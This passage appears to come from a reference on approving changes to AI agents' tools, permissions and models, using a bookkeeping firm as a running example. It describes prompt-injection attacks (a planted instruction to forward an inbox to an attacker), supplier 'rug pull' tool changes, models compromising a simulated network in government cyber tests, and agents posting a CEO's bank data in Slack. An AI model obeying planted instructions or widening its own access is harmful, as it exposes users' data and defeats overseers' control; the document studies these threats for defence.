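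Pinning and the widening rule work well together. The host can record every difference for the approver to look up, but hold the tool only when its inputs widen. Changes in wording would still go through without approval, so for a tool that can send data out or move money, full pinning may be worth the extra approval requests.

### Signed tool versions

Comparing definitions helps only if they come from the right supplier and have not changed in transit. MCP does not require cryptographic proof of either, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems. One of these threats is the "rug pull", in which a supplier gets a harmless tool approved and then changes it.

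Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that suppliers sign every version of a tool's definition. The host checks the signature and compares the version number and content with those in its record of the last approval:

1. If the version is new, the user has to approve it.
2. If the version number is the same but the content differs, the host logs possible tampering and the user has to approve the tool again.
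3. If the version is older than the approved one, the operator's policy determines whether the host allows it, warns the user or blocks it.

ETDI is a form of pinning with proof of origin, so it produces at least as many approval requests as pinning does. It has two advantages over a plain hash. An impostor can't sign as the real supplier without stealing the supplier's key. Its check for older versions could also catch a rollback to a release that lacked a later safety fix, if the supplier labels the version honestly.

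ETDI is weaker against a supplier who changes the tool's behaviour. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves a wallpaper tool to download images. Weeks later, its supplier changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them, and keeps the old version number to avoid a new approval. The proposed defence is to include in the signed definition a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the software behind the tool accepts. But the supplier can add the search without changing the contract, and the supplier also computes the hash. Because a signature proves only who published the definition, and not that the running code matches it, ETDI can miss the same kind of change that every rule missed in the staged tests of Ameur and colleagues.

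### Changes to permissions

Loosening the rules on how an agent may use its tools also expands its authority, even when the tools stay the same. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea of containment to those rules. A policy P lists the tool calls that an agent may make. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, an update to P′ takes effect automatically when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, makes the comparison, so a planted instruction can't change the result.

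In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the next update adds three tools and needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and a further update restricts posts to that name. Because this narrows the policy, it takes effect at once. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the language model follows it and proposes to allow outgoing email, the solver classes the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

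Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. This is weak evidence for the value of approval, because Progent accepted every expansion of permissions automatically in that test. The first policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from starting with few permissions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

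Only 6% of the updates were expansions. An operator shouldn't expect the share to be this low for supplier updates, because the 6% comes from short tasks with a fixed set of tools, and proposals that left the policy unchanged were counted as narrowings. In the server releases, the widening rule would have held roughly half of all changes to inputs for approval.

Neither check replaces the other. When Desktop Commander gained its "shell" input, no operator had edited a policy, so Progent would have had no policy update to compare. A check on tools can miss an increase in permissions, such as the right to edit the ledger.

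### Replacing the model

When a developer replaces only the model, S′ = S and P′ = P, so the update passes every rule described so far, even though it may greatly change what the agent can achieve.

In an extreme case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

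The test shows less about attacks on real companies. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the safeguards were off for all three models, so their absence doesn't explain the difference between the old model and the new ones.

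Suppose a company approved an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and maintained the company's servers through Desktop Commander. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through its own API and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, so switching the agent to that model may take little more than changing a name in a settings file, and its command tool would stay the same. Under the widening rule, adding a "shell" input would need approval but switching models would not, even though the model probably has a far greater effect on how much damage the agent could do with a command line.

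The same switch matters less for the bookkeeping firm, because a model that can break into networks still can't run commands if its only tools enter invoices and email staff. In general, a change of model adds less to what an agent can do when its tools are narrower.

A new model may also be more cautious. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable of carrying out an attack. A containment rule can't determine whether replacing Sol with Astra counts as a widening, because there is no list of allowed values to compare.

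*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) allows for such cases, treating two states of an agent's authority as incomparable when the new one is broader in some respects and narrower in others. Shajari bases authority on evidence, such as test results, and separates the question of whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the agent as it is now. The firm might have let its agent send emails unattended after checking its work on 200 invoices. Those results are still true of the old model, but they may not apply to the new one. The firm would repeat the check, and the agent's authority would change only if the results were different.

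This avoids a new decision about authority after every change, but someone has to know which evidence each change affects. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading. The test shows that the software can carry out the procedure, but not that operators would identify the right evidence. Other work on the problem is at a similar stage. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that an approval covers the model together with its instructions, memory and tools, so changing any of them can make the approval out of date. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) raises the same question and finds that no benchmark yet measures the trade-offs in real deployments.

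A more direct method is to include the model in what the host pins. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, does this for agents that use other agents' services under terms of use. Each record of consent contains a hash of the calling agent's model name, its list of tools and its reasoning configuration, which covers its standing instructions and settings such as how much randomness the model uses. Three events require a new consent:

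- The service publishes new terms.
- The calling agent's hash changes.
- The agent starts acting for a different person.

The second trigger would apply to a switch from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The third covers a change that a comparison of tools or permissions could easily miss. A service can set consent to expire when its own terms change, when the calling agent changes, or in both cases. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might want both.

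The hash has the usual weakness of pinning, since a slight adjustment to the randomness setting changes it just as a new model does. The service also has to trust the hash that the calling agent reports, because it can't verify it. If a developer changes a model without changing its name, the hash stays the same. The agent also gives consent in this design, by reading the new terms and recording whether it accepts them. An operator that wanted a person to decide would have to add that step.

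Of the three rules for tools, only pinning carries over to models, because an operator can tell that the model has changed even when it can't tell whether the new one widens the grant. Asking every time is also more practical for models, since the approver answers one question for the whole agent instead of one for each tool. The answer should depend on what the agent's tools allow. If the agent only enters invoices and emails staff, repeating the original checks may be enough. If it has a command line, the approver should treat the new model as a widening unless tests with that agent's own tools and safeguards show otherwise, whether or not the switch legally counts as a "substantial modification".

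## Who should approve which change?

In most of the examples so far, a partner at the bookkeeping firm has approved the change. For the email connector's update, others could also claim the right to decide. The clients own the invoices that the agent may now send outside the firm, and one of those invoices carries the electrician's bank details. The connector's maker understands the update better than anyone at the firm.

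### Four grounds for being the approver

Someone may have a claim to approve a change because they own the resource at stake, would bear the harm if something goes wrong, can judge the change, or are legally answerable for it. At the bookkeeping firm, different people meet these criteria.

Software permissions are usually based on ownership, so whoever controls an account decides which programs may use it. This gives a clear answer when a resource has one owner. If the firm wanted the agent to read a client's bank statements, only the client could agree. The connector's update is harder, because the firm owns the mailbox and the client owns the attached invoice. The electrician's position is even less clear. The electrician gave the client those bank details to get paid, which doesn't entitle the client or the firm to pass them on to strangers.

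The electrician and the client would bear most of the harm. A fraudster who obtains a genuine invoice can send the client a copy with different bank details, and the client may then pay the fraudster. That risk gives the electrician and the client good reason to examine a change carefully. The firm has less reason, since the update saves its staff time and it would bear only part of the loss. But the electrician doesn't know that the connector exists, and nobody can tell in advance whose invoice will reach the wrong person.

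The connector's maker can best judge the change, followed by whoever maintains the agent for the firm. But the maker wants customers to accept its updates, so its approval would not be an independent check. Expertise is a better reason to consult someone than to let them decide. Microsoft similarly separates the two roles in Entra, its system for managing accounts and access in organisations. It says an agent's owners handle technical administration, while its sponsors are accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to renew its access.

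The firm is most likely to be legally responsible, because it has contracts with its clients and duties over the personal data it handles. That gives the partner a reason to take care and gives anyone with a complaint someone to take it to, but it doesn't make the partner a good judge of other people's risks. The firm might reasonably decide that the update is worth an occasional complaint, while the electrician would not.

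None of the four grounds works for every change, but they can be combined. The owner of a resource should be able to refuse any expansion of the agent's tools or permissions that affects it. If the owners allow a change, the legally responsible party should decide whether to make it, with advice from someone who understands it. The interests of people who might be harmed should limit what everyone else can approve. For the connector's update, this means the partner decides whether the firm will use the expanded tool, and each client decides whether its own invoices may leave the firm.

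A right to refuse is of little use without a working control to exercise it. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) audits a personal agent called Alicia that the author had built and used since January. The only way to correct the agent that was clearly open to an ordinary user was a confirmation step before it sent an email. Most of the other ways required the builder's access or did not exist yet. The author had overlooked this because the builder and the user were the same person. This is one person's account of one agent, but a small firm could easily make the same mistake. A partner who set up the agent can switch off any tool, and may not notice that a client can't.

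### Operators and users in developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Both rank operators and users to settle whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, rather than who should approve changes to an agent.

The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds on the model, then the user's. OpenAI calls that business the "developer", and in this example it is the operator. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has a similar order. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further as far as the operator allows. An operator can give users more freedom, but no more than it has itself. It can also restrict what Claude does for users, but it can't turn Claude against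 their basic interests.

Under either ranking, a client who asks the agent to email a landlord can't override the firm's instruction to write only to staff. The connector's maker is in neither ranking. Both companies want their models to treat instructions in a tool's output as information, not commands, so a message from the connector announcing that the agent may now write to anyone would not count as permission. The constitution also says Claude should treat an approval passed on by another agent as a report that somebody approved, and check it if the consequences could be serious. If the debt-collection agent told the bookkeeping agent that the partner had agreed to outside emails, the bookkeeping agent should look for confirmation.

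These rankings help less when a tool changes, because they resolve conflicts between instructions, and widening a tool adds no instruction. Suppose the firm told the agent to "email whoever can resolve the query" when the connector could reach only staff. After the update, the agent can follow that instruction exactly and write to a landlord, and no other instruction conflicts with it.

The rankings also treat the operator as a single party. A model usually can't tell whether a partner or a trainee wrote the firm's instructions, so the firm has to control who can edit them. The firm can instruct the agent to read a client's bank statements, but the client still has to provide access, because a higher rank doesn't confer ownership. The electrician can't instruct the agent, although under the constitution, Claude should consider the interests of people like the electrician. Both documents govern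 the model's conduct, so operators and platforms have to arrange who is told about a change.

### How GitHub routes a request for more permissions

GitHub, a service where programmers store and work on code, sends different permission changes to different people. Outside companies offer GitHub Apps, programs that work with the code and accounts on GitHub. An organisation *installs* an app to give it access to the organisation's resources, such as its repositories (stores of code). A user *authorises* an app to give it access to their own account and let it act on their behalf. According to GitHub's installation guide, an app may have either kind of access without the other.

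When an app's maker wants more permissions, GitHub's guide for app makers describes the following process:

1. The maker selects the new permissions and can add a note explaining the reason.
2. For permissions over repositories or an organisation, GitHub emails the owners of each organisation that has installed the app. For permissions over users' own accounts, it emails each user who has authorised the app.
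3. The new permissions have no effect on an installation or a user's authorisation until the organisation or user approves them.
4. The maker can receive an automatic message when someone accepts.

If the maker removes a permission, the app loses it immediately and nobody has to approve.

For example, a GitHub app that can read companies' code might ask for permission to edit it as well. If one company accepts and another ignores the email, the app can edit code at the first company but can still only read it at the second. The second company can keep the app without granting the new permission, though GitHub warns approvers that an app may not work as expected without it. An app's maker could pressure customers to accept new permissions by making old features depend on them.

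GitHub's help pages differ on how users are told when an app requests new permissions on their own accounts. According to the guide for app makers, each user gets an email. According to the guide for approvers, GitHub sends no notice if the app requests only account permissions, and the app itself asks the user to authorise it again. The user decides either way, but in the second case the request comes from the app that would receive the permission.

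GitHub also controls who can install an app. A repository administrator, who may be an outside collaborator, can install an app on the repositories they manage if it requests no permissions over the organisation or repository administration. Some organisations found this too loose, so GitHub (2025) added a setting that lets only the organisation's owners install apps and requires repository administrators to send them a request. Requests can also become a burden, and GitHub's *Controlling who can request apps for your organization is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that lets an organisation refuse requests from outside collaborators or from everyone. The "app manager" role lets people manage an app's technical settings but doesn't let them install it on an organisation.

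GitHub makes an exception for large companies that group several organisations into an "enterprise". When an enterprise changes the permissions of an app it owns, all its organisations accept the change automatically (GitHub, 2025). This spares dozens of owners from approving the same internal tool. But the enterprise then both makes and accepts the change, and an organisation's owner can no longer withhold a permission that seems excessive for that team's code. The arrangement is easier to defend when the enterprise owns everything the app can reach. If an accounting platform did the same for the bookkeeping firm, it would be accepting changes on behalf of a separate business and its clients.

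GitHub also limits what an enterprise's owners can approve. Since August 2026, they have been able to install apps made outside the enterprise, but they can't give those apps the permissions to manage every app installation across its organisations (GitHub, 2026). GitHub considers these permissions too powerful to offer without additional safeguards. An app that several enterprises have already installed can't add them.

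This system works because GitHub stands between the app and the code, and can reject any request that exceeds the approved permissions. With the email connector, the maker runs the server and decides what it accepts, so the firm would need its host application or email provider to enforce the old limit.

GitHub's permissions are also broad, so an app with permission to read code could start copying it to a new destination without requesting anything further. Under a similar system, the connector's update might not trigger a new request either, since permission to "send email" would cover both versions. GitHub is therefore a good model for deciding who receives a request, but the firm would still have to compare tool definitions to find out when one is necessary.

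### Administrator consent at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft Entra also separates access to one person's data from access to a whole organisation's. In an example from Microsoft, an agent schedules meetings for a user named Alice and can manage only her calendar. Alice consents to a delegated permission, which lets the agent act on her behalf but never exceed her own access. An agent that draws organisation charts for the whole company needs to read everyone's profile, so an administrator has to grant it an application permission, which doesn't depend on any one user.

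Alice may no longer get to decide. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an August entry in a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that agents created from a shared template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, get an error when they try to ask a user for consent on screen. Administrators have to authorise these agents' delegated permissions beforehand. The change protects an organisation from employees who click "Accept" without reading, but it takes the decision away from the calendar's owner. GitHub leaves the equivalent decision with the user.

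Blueprints also allow one decision to cover many agents. An administrator can let agents inherit either a fixed list of delegated permissions or all of the blueprint's delegated permissions for a given service. With the second option, a permission added to the blueprint passes to its agents without a consent prompt. If an accounting platform ran a separate agent for each client from one blueprint, a single approval would give every client's agent the new permission. Microsoft advises organisations to start with a fixed list. The sponsor notices that Microsoft describes cover expiring access and changes of sponsor, so a sponsor could be accountable for a new permission without having been told about it.

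Microsoft has also changed who can give an administrator's consent. Its AI Administrator role is for people who manage the Copilot assistant and other AI services. In June 2026, the role's description included managing the policies for consent requests, according to *Ai Administrator* (2026), another entry in the documentation log. In September, the role gained the more important power to consent to an agent's delegated permissions, for one user or for everyone in the organisation. Asböck (2026) reports in *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* that Microsoft added this power on or after 18 September, removed it, and had added it again by the 23rd. Seven other roles already had it. The update did not cover application permissions.

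Microsoft's customer notice *AI Admin RBAC updates* announced that AI Administrators would be able to consent to permissions for a whole organisation from March 2026. The exception was application permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. But Asböck found that before 18 September the role could only read the records of delegated permissions. The power to consent may have arrived later than planned, or it may have worked through a different mechanism at first.

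There is a good case for the change, because it can reduce the need to involve the other seven roles in routine decisions about agents, and one of those roles, Global Administrator, has sweeping powers over every account. But a company might have appointed an AI Administrator in August to look after Copilot. By late September, that employee may have been able to let an agent read the email of any colleague it worked for. Microsoft had widened the employee's authority, although no agent had gained a permission and the company had made no new decision. A business that relies on its platform's roles should therefore treat a change in those roles as needing approval too, from someone other than the person who gains the power.

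In June 2026, Microsoft's authorisation page listed AI Administrator among the roles an organisation could assign to an agent. If organisations can still assign it, and Microsoft has not blocked agents from using the role's new approval power, one agent could approve another's permissions.

Some permissions can't be given to an agent, no matter who approves. For example, Microsoft does not allow agents to have full control of all user accounts, even if an administrator consents.

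In Google Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, administrators can approve either an app as a whole or particular kinds of access. An administrator can mark an outside app as trusted, which lets it request any kind of Google data. If the app's maker later wants more, the administrator has in effect already agreed, although users may still see a request. The administrator can instead list the kinds of data the app may request, and a request for anything else needs a new decision. For an agent whose tools change often, the list is safer because it records what the administrator approved in a form that software can enforce.

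### A bank account in a company Slack

Even the right person can't properly assess a request that leaves out important information. In October 2026, the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a technology company's chief executive, appeared in his company's Slack after he connected his bank account to Grok Bot, a product that provides a team of AI agents. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer.

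*Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), SpaceXAI's August launch announcement, advertises bots that share a computer, sign in to the user's tools, message each other independently and pass on context. They return to the user only when something needs approval. This leaves the bots to make much of the judgement about when to ask, and a bot that doesn't recognise posting a bank balance as unusual may do so without asking.

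Mac was the obvious approver, since he owned the bank account and had the most to lose from a leak. When he connected it, the product should have told him which other bots could use the bank data and that one of them could post it in the company's Slack. He could then have refused, or put the finance bot on a separate computer if the product allowed it. Ancell's article says Mac should have read the fine print, which is a little harsh. A launch announcement explains how the product works in general, but a user connecting a bank account needs to know which bots can reach it that day and where they can post.

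The order of the connections also matters. If a bot with Slack access joins the shared computer after the bank account does, the natural approver is whoever manages the company's Slack, and that person may not know that the bot can reach a private bank account. Whenever a new connection joins a shared environment, a product could notify the owner of every resource that the agents there can already reach. In Mac's case, both he and the Slack manager would have received a notice, whichever connection came first.

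The same thing could happen at the bookkeeping firm without anyone buying a new product. The debt-collection agent could start using the same mailbox connection as the agent that can read clients' bank statements. If the two agents also share files or memory, a client's balance could end up in a letter to one of that client's debtors. The employee who sets up the second agent may notice only the mailbox connection. The partner responsible for the first agent needs to be notified, and so do the clients whose bank statements the second agent can now reach.

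### People who never use the agent

The electrician never agreed to deal with an AI agent. The argument for giving such people a say, familiar from politics, is that those affected by a decision should have some influence over it. It is especially strong here because the people who decide benefit from the change. Wider email access saves the firm time and gets clients faster answers, while the electrician takes on more risk and gets little in return.

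Asking everyone is rarely feasible. Suppose the firm has 50 clients and each receives invoices from 40 businesses. The firm would have to contact up to 2,000 businesses about one update to one connector. Many would not reply, so the firm would need a rule for silence as well as for refusals. An electrician whose customers use many such firms would get repeated questions about unfamiliar software.

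There is also a difficulty of principle, which the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in a 2007 article on who should have a vote. The people a decision affects depend on what the decision turns out to be. The firm can list everyone named in its invoices, but it can't know in advance whom the agent will write to by mistake.

Medical research faces a similar problem when an unconscious patient can't consent to a trial of an emergency treatment that has to start within minutes. US rules permit some of these trials, but an ethics board has to approve them, and the researchers must first consult representatives of the communities involved and publicise the plans and risks. These steps would be far too much work for an email connector, but they show that when nobody can ask the people at risk, several weaker protections together can partly replace their consent.

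For the firm, the available substitutes differ a good deal in value:

- **Representatives.** A trade association could negotiate with accounting platforms on behalf of electricians, and a staff body could do so for employees whose pay an agent handles. A client is a poorer representative for the electrician, because the client also benefits from cheap bookkeeping.
- **Regulators.** A regulator can set minimum standards for everyone and punish a firm that ignores them. It will almost never see an individual connector update before it takes effect.
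- **Public notice.** The firm can publish a page explaining what its agent does with details from invoices and how to object. Few people will read it, but a journalist or trade association might, and someone who has received a strange email can find out where it came from.
- **Limits on approval.** The firm can rule out some uses altogether, so that neither a partner nor a client can agree to them.

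Limits are the most useful of these for everyday changes because they protect the electrician without any effort on the electrician's part. GitHub and Microsoft already block certain permissions regardless of who consents. Their limits mainly protect their own customers, but a platform could use the same mechanism to protect outsiders. For example, it could bar the agent from sending a person's bank details to anyone except that person, the client who received the invoice, and the firm. The agent could still ask the electrician about a wrong total.

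A firm that chooses its own limits can also relax them. It would be better if the developer's platform set the most important ones, or if the firm promised them in its contracts with clients, so that the partner can't remove them when busy. A firm also needs to know which tools need limits. Ouilhet Olmos proposes a "consequence map" that would record, for each of an agent's tools, who would be harmed by an error and whether anyone could reverse it. Alicia doesn't have one yet, but a firm with six tools could fit one on a single page.

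When the people at risk are few and the firm knows who they are, it should ask them. For example, if a client wants the agent to handle the medical expenses of three employees, the firm only needs to talk to those three.

### A routing table for the bookkeeping firm

The table below is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it in practice. It applies the combined grounds to the changes at the bookkeeping firm. "Partner" means the partner responsible for client data, and "maintainer" means the employee or contractor who looks after the agent and can explain a change. The partner needs a named deputy for absences. When a sponsor leaves, Entra automatically passes the role to their manager, which avoids a vacancy but may leave the agent with a sponsor who knows nothing about it.

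The limit on bank details applies to every row of the table. Where a row lists a client as an approver, the client decides only about its own data. If the client refuses, the agent's access to that data does not change.

| Change | Who is told | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| The email connector gains a tool for deleting messages | Partner, maintainer | Partner |
| The "send" tool accepts any address | Partner, maintainer, clients; people named in invoices through a public notice | Partner for the firm; each client for its own invoices |
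| The agent can edit the ledger as well as read it | Partner, maintainer, the client whose ledger it is | Partner; also the client, if the ledger is in the client's own account |
| A debt-collection agent starts using the same mailbox connection | Partner, the maintainers of both agents, clients whose data the second agent can now reach | Partner; also each of those clients for its own data |
| The platform moves the agent to a newer model | Partner, maintainer; clients in a routine update | Partner, after the maintainer has repeated the original checks |
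| The connector starts keeping a copy of every message | Partner, maintainer and clients, starting with a notice from the supplier; people named in invoices through a public notice | Partner, who can stop using the connector; each client for its own invoices |
| The platform lets office managers approve new permissions | Partner, maintainer, office manager | Partner |
| A client cuts off access to its bank statements | Partner, maintainer; the client learns which work will stop | Nobody else: the client's decision takes effect at once |
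| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake or limits attachment sizes | Maintainer, through a log | Nobody |

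## How do software suppliers and IT departments announce changes?

The partner at the bookkeeping firm can decide on a change only if somebody reports it. Software suppliers have long had a similar problem with security flaws, because customers often don't know which components are in the products they run. Suppliers now have standard documents for describing components and flaws, and IT departments have procedures for deciding who must approve a change before it goes live. Nobody designed these documents or procedures for agents, but parts of both would help the firm.

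### Documents that describe software and its flaws

Suppose the email connector contains a PDF library (ready-made software that reads attached invoices), and a researcher finds a flaw in the library. The firm needs to know whether it has the library, what the flaw is, and whether the flaw affects this connector. Suppliers answer these questions in separate documents.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, sets out what each entry should contain, including the component's name, version, producer and hash. The list should also cover components inside other components. The supplier should produce a new SBOM for every release and state which information it doesn't know or is withholding. The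 firm could see from the connector's SBOM that the connector contains version 4.2 of the PDF library, but not that this version is faulty.

A security advisory describes a flaw and what customers should do about it. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format from the standards body OASIS Open, lets software read advisories, so a customer's systems can check them against a list of what the customer runs. Version 2.0 became an international standard in 2025, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025).

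A product can contain a faulty component and still be safe, for instance if it never uses the faulty part. A supplier can report this in a VEX statement, which CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines as the status of a product with respect to a vulnerability. The status can be "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". If the connector's maker declares the connector "not affected", the firm can skip an urgent upgrade. But CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) points out that issuing a statement is a business decision for most suppliers, so the firm may never get one.

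The table compares what the firm would learn about the flaw with what it would learn about the update that lets the connector email anyone.

| Document | The flaw in the PDF library | The update that allows outside addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | The connector contains version 4.2 of the library | The connector has a new version number |
| CSAF advisory | Version 4.2 can run code hidden in a PDF; upgrade to 4.3 | Normally none |
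| VEX statement | The connector is not affected, because it never uses the faulty part | None |

These documents work well for defects, but the update adds a feature. The connector's maker could add it without changing any outside component, so the component list might stay the same apart from the connector's own entry. The maker also has no reason to issue a security advisory about software that works as intended.

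CSAF could carry such a notice with little adaptation. OASIS Open's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), a draft of the next version, includes an informational advisory type that suppliers can use for matters other than vulnerabilities. The firm's software could match the notice to the connector automatically. However, CSAF has no standard field for a tool's inputs, so a person would have to read the text to learn that the tool now accepts any address.

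### Who collects the notice?

Suppliers mostly publish these documents for anyone who comes to fetch them. An SBOM may come with the installation, or the supplier may put it at a web address or in a public repository. Under OASIS Open's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.0*, a customer obtains advisories as follows:

1. The customer's software looks for a small file that describes the supplier's advisories. It checks standard locations on the supplier's website and, if those fail, a special domain name.
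2. That file gives the location of a feed or a set of folders, one for each year.
3. The software downloads the advisories.
4. A matching program compares the products named in them with the customer's inventory.

Public advisories must be available without a customer login. OASIS Open reasons that when a flaw is already in the news, nobody should have to piece together the facts from a press release. Some organisations also collect advisories from many suppliers in one place, but none has to include every supplier's.

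This arrangement means the supplier doesn't have to keep a list of every customer's current contacts, and it works even for customers who bought through a reseller. But the supplier can't tell whether the right person has read an advisory, and a customer that doesn't know it runs a product has no reason to look for advisories about it. The bookkeeping firm would need to know that its agent uses this connector, where the maker publishes notices, and which employee should handle them.

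Matching software can help with the first two, but somebody has to record the employee's name in advance. In 2017, a patch notice at the credit bureau Equifax did not reach a developer who knew that a vulnerable system used the affected software. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, addresses this problem with an optional measure, an inventory that identifies the people responsible for each component by name, position or role. Recording a role is safer than recording only a name, because employees leave, but the firm then has to make sure that somebody always holds that role.

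The makers of online services such as the email connector may change them many times a day, and CISA warns that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots through an API instead. Snapshots are good enough for finding an old library, which may sit in a product for years, but they are less useful for approving an agent's tools, because the agent can use a new capability between one snapshot and the next.

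### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes by risk and urgency to help IT departments decide how much scrutiny each one needs.

A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as replacing an employee's laptop with the same model. The organisation assesses and authorises the procedure once, in advance, so staff can follow it without asking again. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation. A team leader might approve a small one, while many organisations send larger ones to a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. An emergency change can't wait for the usual process, for example because attackers are already exploiting a flaw. A small group that can act quickly authorises it, and staff may complete some of the paperwork afterwards.

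Standard changes save the most work because one decision covers a whole class of changes. In the tool releases that Ameur and colleagues compared, an operator that pinned every definition could have avoided 40% of its approval requests for existing tools by approving edits to descriptions and titles in advance. But if a tool can send data out, changes to its wording may matter too much to approve in advance.

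The bookkeeping firm's partner could pre-approve any update that gives the agent no new freedom under the widening rule. Allowing the agent to use outside addresses would still be a normal change. The partner could also pre-approve new releases of the same model, provided the maintainer first repeats the check on 200 invoices. Under ITIL, a change to the procedure itself needs a new assessment, so if the maintainer replaced the 200 invoices with a quick look at five, the partner would have to decide again whether to pre-approve the releases. Medical-device regulators accept a similar arrangement for planned changes to AI software.

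This system's weak point is how it sorts changes. If a connector's supplier can label its own update "minor", the supplier decides whether the firm gets a say. The firm's host should therefore classify the update itself by comparing the old and new definitions, and treat the supplier's label as a hint at most.

Some updates also belong to two classes. The connector's maker might release the fix for the PDF library together with the change that allows outside addresses. The firm needs the fix today but has not yet decided whether to allow outside addresses. If its host or email provider can keep blocking outside recipients, the partner can approve the fix as an emergency and decide about the addresses later. Suppliers could make this easier by releasing security fixes separately from new features.

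### NIST's controls for changes

NIST's catalogue is more specific about what should happen before a change takes effect. US federal agencies use it to secure their systems, and many companies have adopted it too. Three of its controls deal directly with changes:

- **CM-3, configuration change control.** The organisation determines which types of change need control, reviews each proposal with security and privacy in mind, and records its decision.
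- **CM-4, impact analysis.** The organisation works out how a change could affect security and privacy before making it.
- **CM-5, access restrictions for change.** Only people with the right authority can make changes, and technical or physical barriers enforce this.

At the bookkeeping firm, CM-4 is the maintainer's job. The maintainer would read the new definition, notice that invoices could now reach strangers, and explain this to the partner. The partner would then make the decision CM-3 requires. Under CM-5, a trainee who can edit the agent's greeting to clients should not be able to connect a new tool.

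CM-5 is hard to apply to the connector itself, because the firm can enforce limits on its own side but not on the maker's server. It is usually easier to apply to software that an organisation installs on its own machines, since the old version stays in place until somebody installs the new one.

CM-3 has an optional extension, intended for systems where a failure would do serious harm, that comes close to what an agent's operator needs. Software sends each proposed change to the approvers for a decision, highlights any proposal still undecided after a set time, and blocks the change until they approve it. The organisation chooses the approvers and the time limit.

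### Do outside approvals make changes safer?

Research by DORA, a Google programme that studies how organisations build and release software, casts doubt on the idea that a change is safer if more people, or more senior people, have to approve it. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers, operations staff and managers. They reported how often they released software, how long finished code took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes caused a failure. DORA grouped them by their answers into low, medium, high and elite performers. In the low group, between 46% and 60% of changes typically caused a failure, compared with at most 15% in the other groups.

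DORA then examined formal approval by people outside the team, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. Respondents whose organisations required it for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It attributes this to teams saving up work while they wait for approval and then releasing it in larger batches, which are more likely to go wrong. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

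The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks. Two of the four performance measures concern speed, and a team that waits for a board will almost always be slower. The result on failures matters more for safety, but a survey at one point in time can't show what caused them. Organisations may set up boards because their releases keep failing, and DORA observes that they often respond to problems by adding approvals. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy procedures and partly to tightly connected systems. The software that boards oversee may therefore cause some of the harm that seems to come from the boards.

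One sentence in the report is probably a mistake. It says earlier research found that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavier approval went with fewer failures. But the next paragraph cites the same research as finding no such benefit.

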